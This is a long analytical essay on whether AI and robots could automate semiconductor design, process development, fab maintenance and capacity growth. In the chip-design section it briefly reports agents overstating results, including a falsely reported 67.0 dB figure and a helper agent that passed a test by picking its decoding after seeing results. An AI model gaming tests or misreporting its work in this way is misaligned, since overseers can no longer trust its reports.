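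In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. If factories can make all their own replacements and additions, they can keep growing at a constant rate without new ideas, as long as they have materials and energy, whereas software on fixed chips can improve only if researchers keep finding better methods.

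One way to estimate how fast the factories could double is to divide the value of a sector's physical capital by the value it adds in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022, the ratio was 5.4 to 2.6, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to roughly a year or less because they expect AI to run the factories better.

Their other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night under excellent direction might do the work of six, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for the need to build new factories, the added expense of building them quickly, and savings on human planning and management, and again arrive at about a year or less.

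The most recent doubling in the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and they conclude more cautiously in an appendix that early doublings would probably take "a few years". *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses American industrial data to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. This estimate adds little independent support, because Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them to the method based on physical capital.

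Proponents expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make, eventually reaching doubling times of days or weeks. Part of their evidence for that speed is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

Neither method estimates how fast a fab could be copied. An average for American manufacturing includes many factories far simpler than a fab. Robots also need chips, so the loop must include fabs or a substitute for them. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one essential kind of equipment could slow all the rest if its costs fell more slowly and nothing could replace it. EUV machines are an obvious candidate.

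### Where the argument would fail first

Cotra's dates for research come soonest, so if she is wrong about it, the error should show there first. In that case, by the early 2030s agents would be writing almost all the code while people still chose most of the ideas. Companies could still continue to automate production, since her ten-year forecast assumes that they work on physical tasks without waiting for AI research to finish. But they would have to do so without the sudden gain in learning ability that she expects from research.

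The move into production is more likely to fail, even if research goes as she predicts. AI would have to learn from slow, expensive trials, and industry would have to build unusually complex machines quickly. The arguments that both will happen rely mostly on success in software and on averages across manufacturing. AI could therefore reach supremacy in research while fabs still need technicians and the number of chips grows at an ordinary pace.

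Cotra thinks AI might still remove the need for people if humanoid robots fail. Highly capable AI might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves, which would bypass much of today's industry. Lee thinks this technology could take decades to develop, and Cotra has no comparable trend to support a date for it.

As signs of progress on the more conventional route, she would look for better robotic hands, rising production of humanoids and clear improvement in general-purpose robot control over the next two to three years. She would expect this route to take longer if robot control stagnated, or if neither specialised nor general machines were taking over more of the work in fabs and power plants.

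## Whether simulation can replace trials on real silicon

AI systems could learn chipmaking much faster if they could practise in simulation and save real wafers for a final check. Chip designers already work roughly this way, writing, testing and correcting a chip in software before a fab makes it, so chip design shows how far AI can get when most trials run in software. It is much harder to develop a new manufacturing process in software, largely because good simulations depend on measurements from a process that already works.

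### Chip design

A design team first writes register-transfer-level (RTL) code that describes what the chip should do. It then verifies the code, using simulations and mathematical proofs to look for cases where the chip would behave incorrectly. In physical implementation, software turns the code into a layout by placing the components and routing wires between them. After a last round of checks, known as sign-off, the team hands the layout over for manufacture, a step called tape-out.

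Writing a simple design now takes very little time or expertise. *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026) describes 18 high-school students with no experience of chip design who worked with an AI assistant for 90 minutes. All eight groups finished a working design for a small video chip in an old 130-nanometre process.

Companies now sell or promise AI agents for the harder stages. In autumn 2026, TSMC introduced an AI Design Kit, which gives agents the foundry's knowledge of its own processes in usable form. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026), agents with the kit can turn a short plain-language request into the scripts that place and route a chip in A14, one of TSMC's upcoming processes. Engineers may spend weeks on such scripts. Other agents run the design software around the clock, reading its output and changing its settings between runs. A14 has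 3.6 times as many design rules as TSMC's N5 generation, which makes the work harder to do by hand.

Mynavi News (2026) reported from a company event in Tokyo that TSMC claims the kit makes digital design 3 to 5 times as productive, analogue and radio design up to 6 times, and the repair of design-rule violations 1.5 times. The sixfold figure seems to include a threefold gain that TSMC had already achieved with earlier automation. People still choose the architecture, write or approve the logic and set the targets. Tom's Hardware adds that TSMC has not disclosed how much time the kit saves on an actual project, or demonstrated a design that went from specification to tape-out without people.

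In June, the design software maker Cadence (2026) announced a "fully autonomous virtual engineer" for chip design. It claims its agents can validate RTL code more than 40 times faster, which would cut a typical five-week loop to less than a day. Cadence wrote that Nvidia's engineers "will" use the agents this way, so the figure is at least partly a forecast. Engineers would still supervise the results, and Cadence planned to give the first customers access in the second half of 2026.

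Zang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, use a stricter scale. At its top level, AI takes a chip from code to finished layout with no human intervention. They put current systems one level lower, with agents carrying out tasks while people monitor them. In December 2025, they reported that no agent based on a language model had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without a person in the loop. (AlphaChip, a Google system of a different kind, has contributed to industrial chips, but it handles only the placement of large blocks.)

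Nobody appears to have published such a tape-out since. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026) comes closest. It describes an AI agent that designed an analogue-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number. Yoshioka gave the agent a specification, some standard instructions and a simplified version of an earlier design for a different process. The agent wrote programs to generate the circuit and its layout, ran the design software, read the results and tried again. Each round took from a few minutes to tens of minutes. After 18.9 hours with no further human help, the agent had a layout that passed sign-off.

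The agent's hardest problem shows why design suits AI so well. The converter worked as a circuit diagram but lost much of its accuracy once the simulation included the electrical effects of the wiring. The agent removed these effects one at a time until it found that uneven coupling between wires was the cause. It then wrote a small model of the fault, rearranged the layout and predicted a signal quality of 63.9 decibels, close to the 63.6 decibels the full simulation gave.

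This is still far from an industrial chip. The converter is one block designed for an old, open manufacturing process. The simulations left out noise and random differences between components, and Yoshioka reports no measurements on silicon. Another agent, given only the specification and the standard instructions, failed to reach sign-off by the deadline, even with advice from a person and help from a stronger AI model.

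The agents also claimed successes they had not achieved. One reported 67.0 decibels because the software had mishandled the coupling between wires, and a corrected simulation gave 57.7. A helper agent passed a test by choosing how to decode the converter's output after seeing the results, which would not work on a real chip without calibration. A supervising agent caught both errors by checking the work independently. *Between Spark and Silicon* warns that an agent that misreads a specification can repeat the mistake in its tests, and the faulty design will then pass.

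### What faster design does for the whole project

A large speed-up in one task may do little for a project. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If a task takes a fraction $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, and the tasks follow one another, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

*Between Spark and Silicon* gives an example that assumes writing the design takes 20% of a project's time. Making the writing 20 times faster would make the whole project $1/(0.8 + 0.01) \approx 1.235$ times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the project would be only 1.25 times as fast. The true share of time spent on writing will vary between projects.

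Verification offers more room for improvement because it takes over 60% of the design cycle, according to Zang and colleagues. If Cadence's agents made all of that 60% run 40 times faster, the whole design cycle would run about 2.4 times faster. This estimate assumes more than Cadence claims, since its claim covers only one kind of verification loop.

The same formula applies to TSMC's claims. Some of its customers want to shorten chip development from 18 months to 12, a 1.5-fold speedup. If the AI Design Kit makes the tasks it covers 3 to 5 times faster, those tasks would have to take up 42% to 50% of the original schedule to meet that goal. This assumes that a productivity gain shortens the schedule for those tasks by the same factor, which it may not if people are waiting for something else.

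Many chips also fail the first time a fab makes them. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites a 2024 Wilson Research Group survey in which respondents reported first-silicon success for only 14% of chip projects, meaning the chip did not have to be corrected and manufactured again. Three quarters of projects ran behind schedule. Respondents were describing their own projects, and a vendor sponsored the survey.

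The 14% figure does not show that simulation is inaccurate in the other 86% of cases. Some chips fail because the specification was wrong, and others because the team had no time to run a simulation that could have caught the error. AI may help a lot with the second problem. But when the team misses an error, it has to go back to the fab and may wait months for a new version.

### Why a new process needs so many wafers

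Designers can rely on their simulations largely because the foundry has already made and measured transistors in the same process. It uses the results to build the models it gives customers. Engineers developing a new process do not yet have those measurements. They have to find settings for hundreds of steps, and the right settings for one step depend on the others.

Suppose a machine deposits a film that is slightly too thick near the edge of the wafer. An etch timed for the centre will then stop short at the edge. The engineer can lengthen the etch, but this may damage the layer beneath the film at the centre, and the damage may matter only when a later machine fills the holes with metal. Heat can link steps that are much further apart, because a hot step late in the route can move atoms implanted in an early step. A recipe can therefore work well in a test of one step and fail in the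 full process.

Small failure rates add up over a long route, just as small rates of human intervention do. If a chip has to survive 1,000 independent steps that each succeed 99.9% of the time, about 37% of chips survive ($0.999^{1000}$). At 99.99% per step, about 90% survive. Engineers therefore have to tell a step that ruins one chip in 1,000 from a step that ruins one in 10,000. A wafer holds only about 65 large AI chips of roughly 8 square centimetres each, so a single wafer would usually show no failure from either step.

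For defects that fall at random, engineers often use the defect density $D$, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A chip with area $A$ has $AD$ such defects on average, and the share of chips with none is

$$Y = e^{-AD}.$$

For an 8 cm² chip, a density of 0.1 defects per cm² gives a yield of $e^{-0.8}$, or 45%. Halving the density to 0.05 raises the yield to $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%, which gives the fab about 50% more good chips per wafer. A 1 cm² chip would improve only from 90% to 95%, so makers of large AI chips have unusually large gains to make from removing the last defects. Defects tend to cluster, which makes the actual yield somewhat higher than the formula predicts, and some chips include spare circuits that can replace damaged ones.

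The formula also helps explain why some defects appear only in high-volume production. If 1,000 steps contribute equally to a density of 0.1 fatal defects per cm², each adds 0.0001, or one fatal defect per 10,000 cm². A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 707 cm², so an engineer would have to run about 14 wafers to expect one fatal defect from a particular step, and many more to tell whether a new recipe had made such defects rarer.

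Other faults affect whole wafers. If a fault occurs in one wafer in 1,000, a fab has to process about 3,000 wafers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Some faults develop with use, as when residue builds up on the wall of an etching chamber and eventually flakes off. A simulation will usually miss such a fault unless its developers already know that it can happen and roughly how often.

### How many trials fit into a year

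An advanced process has a cycle time of 14 to 20 weeks, so a fab can complete only two or three full trials a year when each depends on the result of the last. Testing the chips and deciding what to change takes more time. Fabs can move urgent lots to the front of the queue, but the wafers still need their processing time on every machine.

Short tests ease this limit. Engineers run only the steps they want to study, rather than making a complete chip, and measure the result on simple test patterns. If a short test takes two weeks, they can run 26 in sequence in a year. The patterns can repeat the same tiny structure millions of times, which makes rare faults easier to find. But engineers learn little from a short test about how a change will affect the steps it leaves out.

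Fabs can run several lots of wafers in parallel. A fab that started one lot a week would get about 50 results a year, and it could compare many recipes at once by treating the wafers within each lot differently. But the engineers would have to start 13 to 19 more lots before they saw the first result, so they would be choosing those experiments without knowing whether the first one had worked.

AI can help without simulating an entire fab. It could rule out poor recipes in advance, or choose parallel trials that provide more information. Suppose a new process needs nine full rounds of trials, one after another, at 17 weeks each, which takes almost three years. If simulation and better planning cut the nine rounds to three, the work would take about a year. An AI that only analysed each result instantly would save much less time, because making the wafers takes most of each round.

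### Engineers against algorithms at Lam Research

Lam Research, which makes etching machines, has tested how well algorithms can choose such trials. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes the test as a game. The players used a simulator because real wafers and machines vary too much for a fair contest and would have been very expensive.

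The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide by choosing a recipe of 11 settings, including pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. After each attempt, the simulator returned six measurements and a cross-sectional picture of the hole. In the game, each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000, based on the cost of real trials. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

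Six engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000. The junior engineers spent about twice as much as the seniors to make the same progress. All six improved quickly at first, then struggled to get every measurement right at the same time.

The engineers competed against three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Each version ran 100 times, starting from random recipes. Only 13 of the 300 runs reached the target for less than the best engineer spent. The researchers stopped the others at $105,000, except for one, which reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

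The algorithms did much better when they took over from the best engineer partway through. In this "human first–computer last" approach, the engineer ran the early trials and narrowed the range of settings, then had no further say. With the best algorithm and handover point, the median cost was $52,000, about half what the engineer had needed alone. Handing over too early left the algorithm with too little information, while handing over too late meant the engineer had already paid for fine adjustments that the algorithm could have made more cheaply.

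Part of the saving came from the narrower range, and the engineer's main contribution was knowing how to choose it. A random recipe within it had a 0.27% chance of success, 90 times higher than in the original range.

The 2023 result is weak evidence about what AI can do now. The algorithms started with no information about etching and could not use the pictures. They also had to submit recipes one at a time at $2,000 each, while an engineer typically submitted four at once, at $1,250 each. A current language model has been trained on a lot of text about plasma and etching, so it might be able to do some of what the engineer did at the start.

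In other ways, the game was easier than real process development, because it involved only one step and the simulator had little of the drift and variation of real machines. The Lam team concedes in the abstract of a later talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, that the virtual environment is "not precisely predictive". Kanarik and colleagues expected human expertise to remain essential for the foreseeable future. They also suggested building knowledge of the process into the algorithms, so that engineers could hand over to them sooner.

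### What has followed

Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, took up the Lam task with one of the original researchers on the team. They trained a neural network to imitate the etching machine, then used this imitation to train a smaller network to work backwards from the desired hole to a recipe before testing it on the machine itself. The smaller network met all six targets after five rounds on the machine, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combination of engineer and algorithm and 84 for a senior engineer working alone.

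The comparison is weaker than it looks because the "machine" was another simulation, based on artificial data. The rival figures come from the 2023 paper, so the methods were not tested under identical conditions. The five rounds also exclude the data needed to train the imitation. The winning recipe etches to a depth of 2,255.6 nanometres, close to the 2,250 minimum of the target range, so a drift of 6 nanometres in a real machine could take it out of range.

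*VPEvolve* (2026) gives a language model the kind of background knowledge that the Lam algorithms lacked. The model tunes the software that works out how to distort the reticle's pattern, so its "recipes" are software settings and commands. It can consult process manuals and examine the layout around an error, and after each trial it updates its notes on what seems to work, including counterexamples. With ten runs of a commercial tool per case, it achieved a lower maximum error in the position of printed edges than seven other methods on both layers tested. This suggests that written knowledge can replace some trial and error. But all the trials ran in software, on a benchmark based on an open 45-nanometre design kit, and no fab printed the results.

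Chipmakers are also making their simulations faster. Nvidia and TSMC claim that Nvidia's software runs TSMC's chemistry simulations 50 times faster on average, IT-Online reports. They also claim a 20% to 50% improvement in the cost-effectiveness or cycle time of computational lithography, and an unquantified "significant" reduction in process variation. Faster software makes a simulation more accurate only if engineers use the time saved to include more physics or test more cases. TSMC is also exploring a virtual fab called FabTwin, mainly to compare machine layouts before installation. This could help TSMC plan a building, but not determine which recipe will work inside a machine.

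AI can also speed up learning from real wafers by finding the cause of a failure sooner. *SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) presents a group of agents that combine an inspection image with readings from the machine and records of similar defects. In 48 seconds, they produce a report with likely causes and suggested changes to the recipe. An expert's comparable review and report can take several hours. A full failure analysis usually takes days or weeks, but it includes physical examination of the chip, which the agents do not do.

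SemiFA classified 92.1% of 140 test images correctly, but about a third of the 930 images in its dataset are patterns drawn by a program. One AI model wrote the explanations that go with the images, and another graded SemiFA's reasoning about causes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often SemiFA would find the true cause in a working fab.

Dobrovsky, Schekotihin and Burmer (2025), in *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents*, worked with real records at the chipmaker Infineon. Their assistant searches past cases and internal documents to answer engineers' questions. It repeatedly planned steps it could not carry out, such as manual electrical testing. The paper presents the assistant as a tool for the engineers who do the analysis.

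### What would settle the point

*Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* describes future fabs where AI would propose, run and revise experiments in simulation. Engineers would run a few real wafers only to calibrate the simulation and confirm its predictions. This is difficult for a new process because reliable data on each new combination of materials is scarce, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* explains, and a model trained on very few examples tends to memorise them. Fabs also keep much of their data secret.

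The decisive evidence would be a new process that reached its target yield with far fewer wafers than earlier processes needed. The Samsung engineer who expects fabrication to stay slow asked for simulations that predict yield without real wafers, but a large drop in the number of wafers would be easier to check and almost as important. The Lam game and the later work on its etching task cannot provide this evidence because both used only simulators. TSMC's claims about the AI Design Kit do not provide it either, because they concern the productivity of designers, who work with a process after engineers have developed it.

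For a fair comparison, a chipmaker would have to report how many wafers and full rounds it used and how many months passed. It would also have to report the chip's size, since a high yield is much easier to reach with a small chip. The process would have to be new in important respects, because a fab that reuses most of its old recipes needs fewer trials. Some wafers would still go to customers for qualification.

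Better planning alone could reduce the number of full rounds of trials from nine to eight. If a chipmaker needed only two or three rounds on one process, and again on the next, simulation would be providing most of the knowledge that now requires real silicon.

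## What people still do in an automated fab, and whether robots could do it

Even if chipmakers could develop a new process almost entirely in software, they would still have to run it on machines that wear out. Maintaining those machines is much of the physical work that people still do in a leading fab.

### What already runs without people

In a modern fab, a batch of wafers can usually travel from one machine to the next without anyone touching it. Dispatching software chooses the next machine based on which machines are free and which orders are late. A hoist on a ceiling track picks up the sealed box of wafers and lowers it at that machine. The manufacturing execution system, software that tracks production, identifies the product in the box and loads the matching recipe. While the machine works, other software compares its sensor readings with their usual pattern. Some of these systems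 use AI and can stop a machine by themselves, according to Dong-Ilbo's *‘AI 공장장’이 반도체 설계-제조 총괄… 숙련공 노하우도 익힌다* (2026).

Older fabs have less of this equipment. In some, workers still push boxes of wafers on carts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*. Even modern fabs need people to unpack supplies and move materials between floors. Mobile robots could take over many of these jobs without major building work. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC has tried them for inspection rounds at its Fab 12A, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*. Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, can read dials and detect air leaks.

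Repairs are much less automated. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*, contractors and on-site engineers maintain the machines at Samsung. People also install new machines, bring spare parts and deal with faults that the software does not recognise.

Chipmakers publish little about staffing at individual fabs, so it is hard to say how many people this work takes. Samsung's chip division had about 70,000 employees at the start of 2026, according to Dong-Ilbo's *스스로 판단하는 ‘AI 팩토리’… 반도체 설계속도 20배 빨라져* (2026), but that includes designers, researchers and office staff. In Cotra and Lee, Cotra suggested that someone should find out how physically automated TSMC is. A single automation rate would not answer that question, since a fab could automate 99% of its wafer movements and still depend on people for every repair.

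### Changing a worn part

The plasma in an etching machine leaves residue on the chamber walls and slowly erodes the ring around the wafer, so a technician periodically has to wipe the walls and fit a new ring. The start of this job is already largely automatic. Software takes the machine out of production and pumps flush out the toxic gases before air enters the chamber, but a person then has to open it.

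A robot would first have trouble getting into the machine. It has to fit between neighbouring machines, lift the lid, reach into a confined space and take out the parts in the right order. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, part locations and maintenance procedures differ between machines, so Samsung has to standardise the work before robots can do it. The company is reportedly already defining where robots will travel and work, and how the fab will store parts for them.

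The robot also has to pick the right ring. Rings for two versions of a machine may look almost identical, but a slightly thicker one could change how the edge of every wafer etches. Readable labels may solve this better than sharper vision. Shim's *Introducing the Korea Autonomous Fab Working Group* describes how chipmakers and their suppliers in South Korea have been working on standard part codes that machines can scan. They are also standardising how parts are packaged.

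Resealing the chamber is harder. An O-ring, a loop of rubbery material, sits in a groove and keeps air out of the vacuum. If it twists, the chamber may leak. A technician can feel whether the ring is lying properly, even when a hand blocks the view. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, said that fitting an O-ring and driving a screw are still very difficult for robots. He said the human hand has 23 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), more than most robot hands have. Warner seems to have made these remarks in 2024, when Lam Research had just put its first maintenance robot into a production fab, so robot hands may have improved since.

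Contamination can spoil an otherwise perfect repair. A robot's joints and cables shed particles as they move, and a gripper that has held a dirty ring can carry residue to its clean replacement. People also shed particles and transfer residue, even in cleanroom suits, so a well-designed robot might cause less contamination than a technician. Shim's working group is discussing cleanliness rules for robots that carry parts.

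Once the chamber is closed, the fab has to requalify it. Pumps restore the vacuum, the machine checks for leaks, and a few spare wafers go through to condition the walls. Measurements on test wafers then show whether the etch rate and particle count are back to normal. This can run almost automatically as long as the results are good. But what looks like a slight leak could come from a twisted O-ring, a scratched groove, a loose bolt, or moisture still leaving the walls. If it is moisture, the fab only has to wait, but otherwise someone has to reopen the chamber and repeat much of the job. An AI system with access to the machine's history might decide better than a technician whether to wait or reopen the chamber, but a person or robot would still have to do the physical work.

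Even a small failure rate matters in a fab because there are so many machines to maintain. A typical fab has hundreds that each need regular, complex maintenance, according to Lam's announcement in Semiconductor Digest. If a fab had 500 machines that each needed one such job a month, robots that completed 99% of jobs unaided would need human help five times a month. At 99.9%, they would need help about six times a year, which a few travelling engineers could provide. With no people, the fab would lose about six machines a year, and production would stop once it had lost every machine that could do a particular essential step.

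### Robots that already do maintenance

Lam introduced its maintenance robot, Dextro, in December 2024, when several advanced fabs were already using it. Dextro is a collaborative robot that can work safely alongside people. It has an arm on a mobile base, with interchangeable tools for three main tasks, and fits consumable parts more than twice as accurately as people do by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lam Research unveils Dextro, a maintenance robot for fabs*. It can also clean etching chambers (Price, 2024, *Lam Research Introduces Dextro*). A human operator controls it, but the fab no longer has to send a team of technicians into the machine for these tasks.

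The accuracy figure comes from Lam, which sells the robot. Even if it is right, Dextro may need help often. But Dextro suggests that some maintenance does not require a human-like hand. A chipmaker can buy a tool that fits one kind of bolt, or ask its supplier to redesign a part so that a simple gripper can hold it.

SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker, uses collaborative robots to move heavy objects and handle toxic substances. The company reports that related accidents have fallen by 75% since it introduced the robots, according to Dong-A Ilbo. Safety can therefore justify buying robots even when they replace few workers.

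### Whether the body or the control is the problem

Whether robots could eventually do all of a technician's work depends partly on what limits them today. Cotra leans towards blaming poor control, while Lee also doubts that their bodies are good enough, especially the hands. He argues that dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is a matter of physics, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

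Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, has made a more specific argument about touch. Collier, summarising it in the debate between Cotra and Lee, understood him to mean that engineers do not yet have sensors that can record the signals people rely on when they handle things. If Brooks is right, training a robot on more video would help only so much, because video lacks this information. For example, a person might be able to feel that an O-ring is twisted even when it looks fine on camera.

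Collier also gave the usual reply that robots can use different senses. Self-driving cars make up for the weaknesses of cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand could similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared ones.

Having a skilled technician do the job by operating the robot remotely could help show whether the robot's body or its control is the limitation. If the technician succeeds, the body is good enough and the control needs to improve. Dextro comes close to such a test because a person operates it. Lam's accuracy claim, if correct, suggests that the body is good enough for fitting consumable parts. It is weaker evidence about general-purpose hands, because Dextro uses tools made for its particular tasks.

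Evidence from outside fabs is mixed on whether robots need more complex hardware. Epoch AI notes that software has often compensated for limited robot hardware, citing the company Physical Intelligence, which achieved high-precision tasks with simple grippers. Tesla has chosen more complex hardware, with roughly 50 actuators (the motors and similar parts that produce movement) in each hand of its current Optimus humanoid.

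A fab may soon provide better evidence. In November 2026, TecnoAndroid's *Samsung prepara i robot per le fabbriche di chip entro il 2028* reported that GlobalFoundries would become the first chipmaker to try humanoids, using Boston Dynamics' Atlas. The most useful results would be how often Atlas needs help with a task and how long it runs between repairs, but companies do not always release such figures. Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) notes that the news about Samsung's robots left out how long they take for each operation and how often people have to intervene.

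### What chipmakers mean by an autonomous fab

Tom's Hardware's earlier report, *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*, gave Samsung's goal as fully unmanned chip production by 2030. Samsung (2026) has since announced that it plans to turn all its factories, not only its fabs, into "AI-Driven Factories" by that year, but it does not promise factories without people. AI agents would handle quality control, production and logistics, while robots would help run the lines, carry materials and assemble products.

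Samsung's chip division created a team for fab robots in September 2026, and the team will probably start with maintenance. According to *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (이, 2026), Samsung intends to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate the technology in 2027 and put robots into its fabs from 2028. That leaves about two years before the 2030 target, so Samsung seems unlikely to have a fab with no technicians by then.

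Reports give different dates for SK hynix's plans. In February 2026, Dong-A Ilbo wrote that the company's first fab at Yongin, due in 2027, would aim to have AI carry out every operation without human intervention. A month later, Do Seung-yong, the company's head of digital transformation, gave 2030 as the target for an autonomous fab. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* describes three parts of the plan: AI that uses engineers' expertise to support decisions, robots and smarter transport that would do more of the physical work, and a digital twin (a simulated copy of the fab) that would let engineers test changes without stopping production. The robots would also help with chemicals and equipment maintenance, according to *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 선언…'생산·제조 혁신' 추진*.

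Do said that AI had already cut processing times by more than half in areas such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis. He was describing software that helps engineers decide what to do, not robots that make repairs.

His reason for automating was that demand for AI chips is growing faster than the industry can build fabs (The Korea Times, 2026), so chipmakers have to get more out of the fabs they already have. SK hynix, at least, expects automation to raise output, but Lee questioned whether it would in his debate with Cotra.

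Micron, the American memory maker, is working with Samsung and SK hynix on common charging equipment for fab robots. The project is at an early stage, but it suggests that all three expect to use robots from several manufacturers. TSMC evidently expects to need technicians in 2030, when the facility apprentices who start this year will finish their training.

Samsung and SK hynix now seem to call a fab "autonomous" mainly when software makes most operating decisions and robots do more of the physical work. Such a fab could still need its technicians to keep running, and if it did, it would fall short of what Cotra calls adequacy, however few people it employed.

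### How fast robot production could grow

A humanoid that could do a technician's work would still have to go into mass production. If annual output starts at $N_0$ and doubles every $T$ years, the time it takes to reach $N$ is

$$t = T \log_2\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right).$$

If robot production starts at 10,000 a year and doubles annually, it reaches a million a year after about 6.6 years and 100 million a year after about 13.3.

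Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 are higher, at about 16,000 humanoids, with output doubling every six months. If that continued, output would reach a million a year after three years and 100 million after a little more than six. But Epoch considers the current pace anomalous, partly because the numbers are so small. Output of more established robots grows more slowly. For four-legged robots, it was about 81,000 in 2025 and doubles every 10 months. For robotic arms, it was about 570,000 and takes around eight years to double, although factories have found arms useful for decades.

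Producers also need time to build factories. Epoch thinks a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China if money were not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an old car plant could take six to ten months.

Among parts, precision reducers limit humanoid production the most. These are gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The typical humanoid Epoch describes has six reducers of one kind and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind and 2 million of the second each year, so each supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. If humanoid production doubled annually from 16,000 a year, it would reach this limit in about five years.

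Reducer suppliers can expand, since making reducers requires neither a cleanroom nor nanometre precision. But a robot with complex hands could need three or more times as many reducers. Epoch does not expect this to matter much at first, because warehouses and light manufacturing can use robots with simpler hands. Fab maintenance, however, may need the complex ones.

To estimate how much faster production could grow, Epoch supposes that robots become useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027, when humanoid output might be about 200,000 a year. Epoch thinks a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year seems clearly achievable at the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Doubling every year from 200,000 would give 1.6 million, near the bottom of the clearly achievable range.

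Some historical evidence supports faster growth. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter-plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. American synthetic rubber production grew even faster, but the industry still took four years to build from almost nothing. Epoch's scenario assumes that people run the expansion and leaves out robots that build other robots.

Fabs alone would not need a huge number of humanoid robots, though AI production as a whole would need far more. If 200 fabs each needed 1,000, the total would be 200,000, about a year's output at the rate Epoch projects for the end of 2027.

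The number of robots at work also depends on how long each one lasts. If factories made 10 million humanoids a year and each lasted five years, the number at work would level off at 50 million. If each lasted only a week, it would level off at about 190,000, too few even for the 200 fabs.

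## How fast fabs, lithography machines and power supply can grow

Before robots can maintain a fab, someone has to put up the building, fill it with machines that only a few companies make, and connect it to enough electricity. Even if AI did all the engineering, the fab could still open years after the decision to build it, because contractors have to pour concrete, opticians have to polish mirrors for lithography machines, and the owner has to wait in a queue for equipment. Some of this delay is physical. Better planning could shorten the rest, which comes from permits, financing, or suppliers that did not expect so much demand.

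### How lead times grow with investment

Epoch AI estimates how long a lab has to wait for computing power, based on the lab's total investment. The estimates cover roughly the time from planning a new model to releasing it.

| Main constraint | Total investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
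| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre | $10 billion to $30 billion | 1 to 3 years |
| Building a very large power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A laboratory can rent a thousand chips within days because a cloud company already owns them. Larger scales require new construction: first a building, then a power plant, and finally a fab to make the chips. Epoch's rule of thumb is that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing power.

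Epoch applies the rule to OpenAI, which it says had over $15 billion of computing power in mid-2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch expects OpenAI to reach that level around 2035.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. Lead time grows by one year per tenfold increase, so each 2.2-fold step adds about 0.34 years ($\log_{10} 2.2 \approx 0.34$). If investors wait for the results of one step before they pay for the next, the first step takes 1 year, the second 1.34, the third 1.68, and so on. Getting from $15 billion to a trillion then takes about 5.3 steps and 9.3 years, ending in late 2034.

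More than half of the four-year delay in this calculation comes from the investors' caution. If they committed the whole sum at the start, they would incur the extra lead time only once, for a delay of about 1.8 years. The result also depends heavily on how much time the rule adds for a tenfold increase. Epoch considers it plausible that the increase adds only four months, and the same calculation then gives early 2032.

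Chipmakers may already be growing less cautious about adding capacity. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in a July 2026 ASML video interview that processor and memory makers were signing long-term agreements with their own customers, which encouraged them to commit to new capacity. A chipmaker with such an agreement can commit to a new fab before it knows how profitable the last one was.

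Longer lead times would not immediately slow the growth of training runs. Epoch's estimates cover a laboratory's total computing power, and laboratories could keep increasing the size of their training runs fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of that total.

### Where the time goes in a new fab

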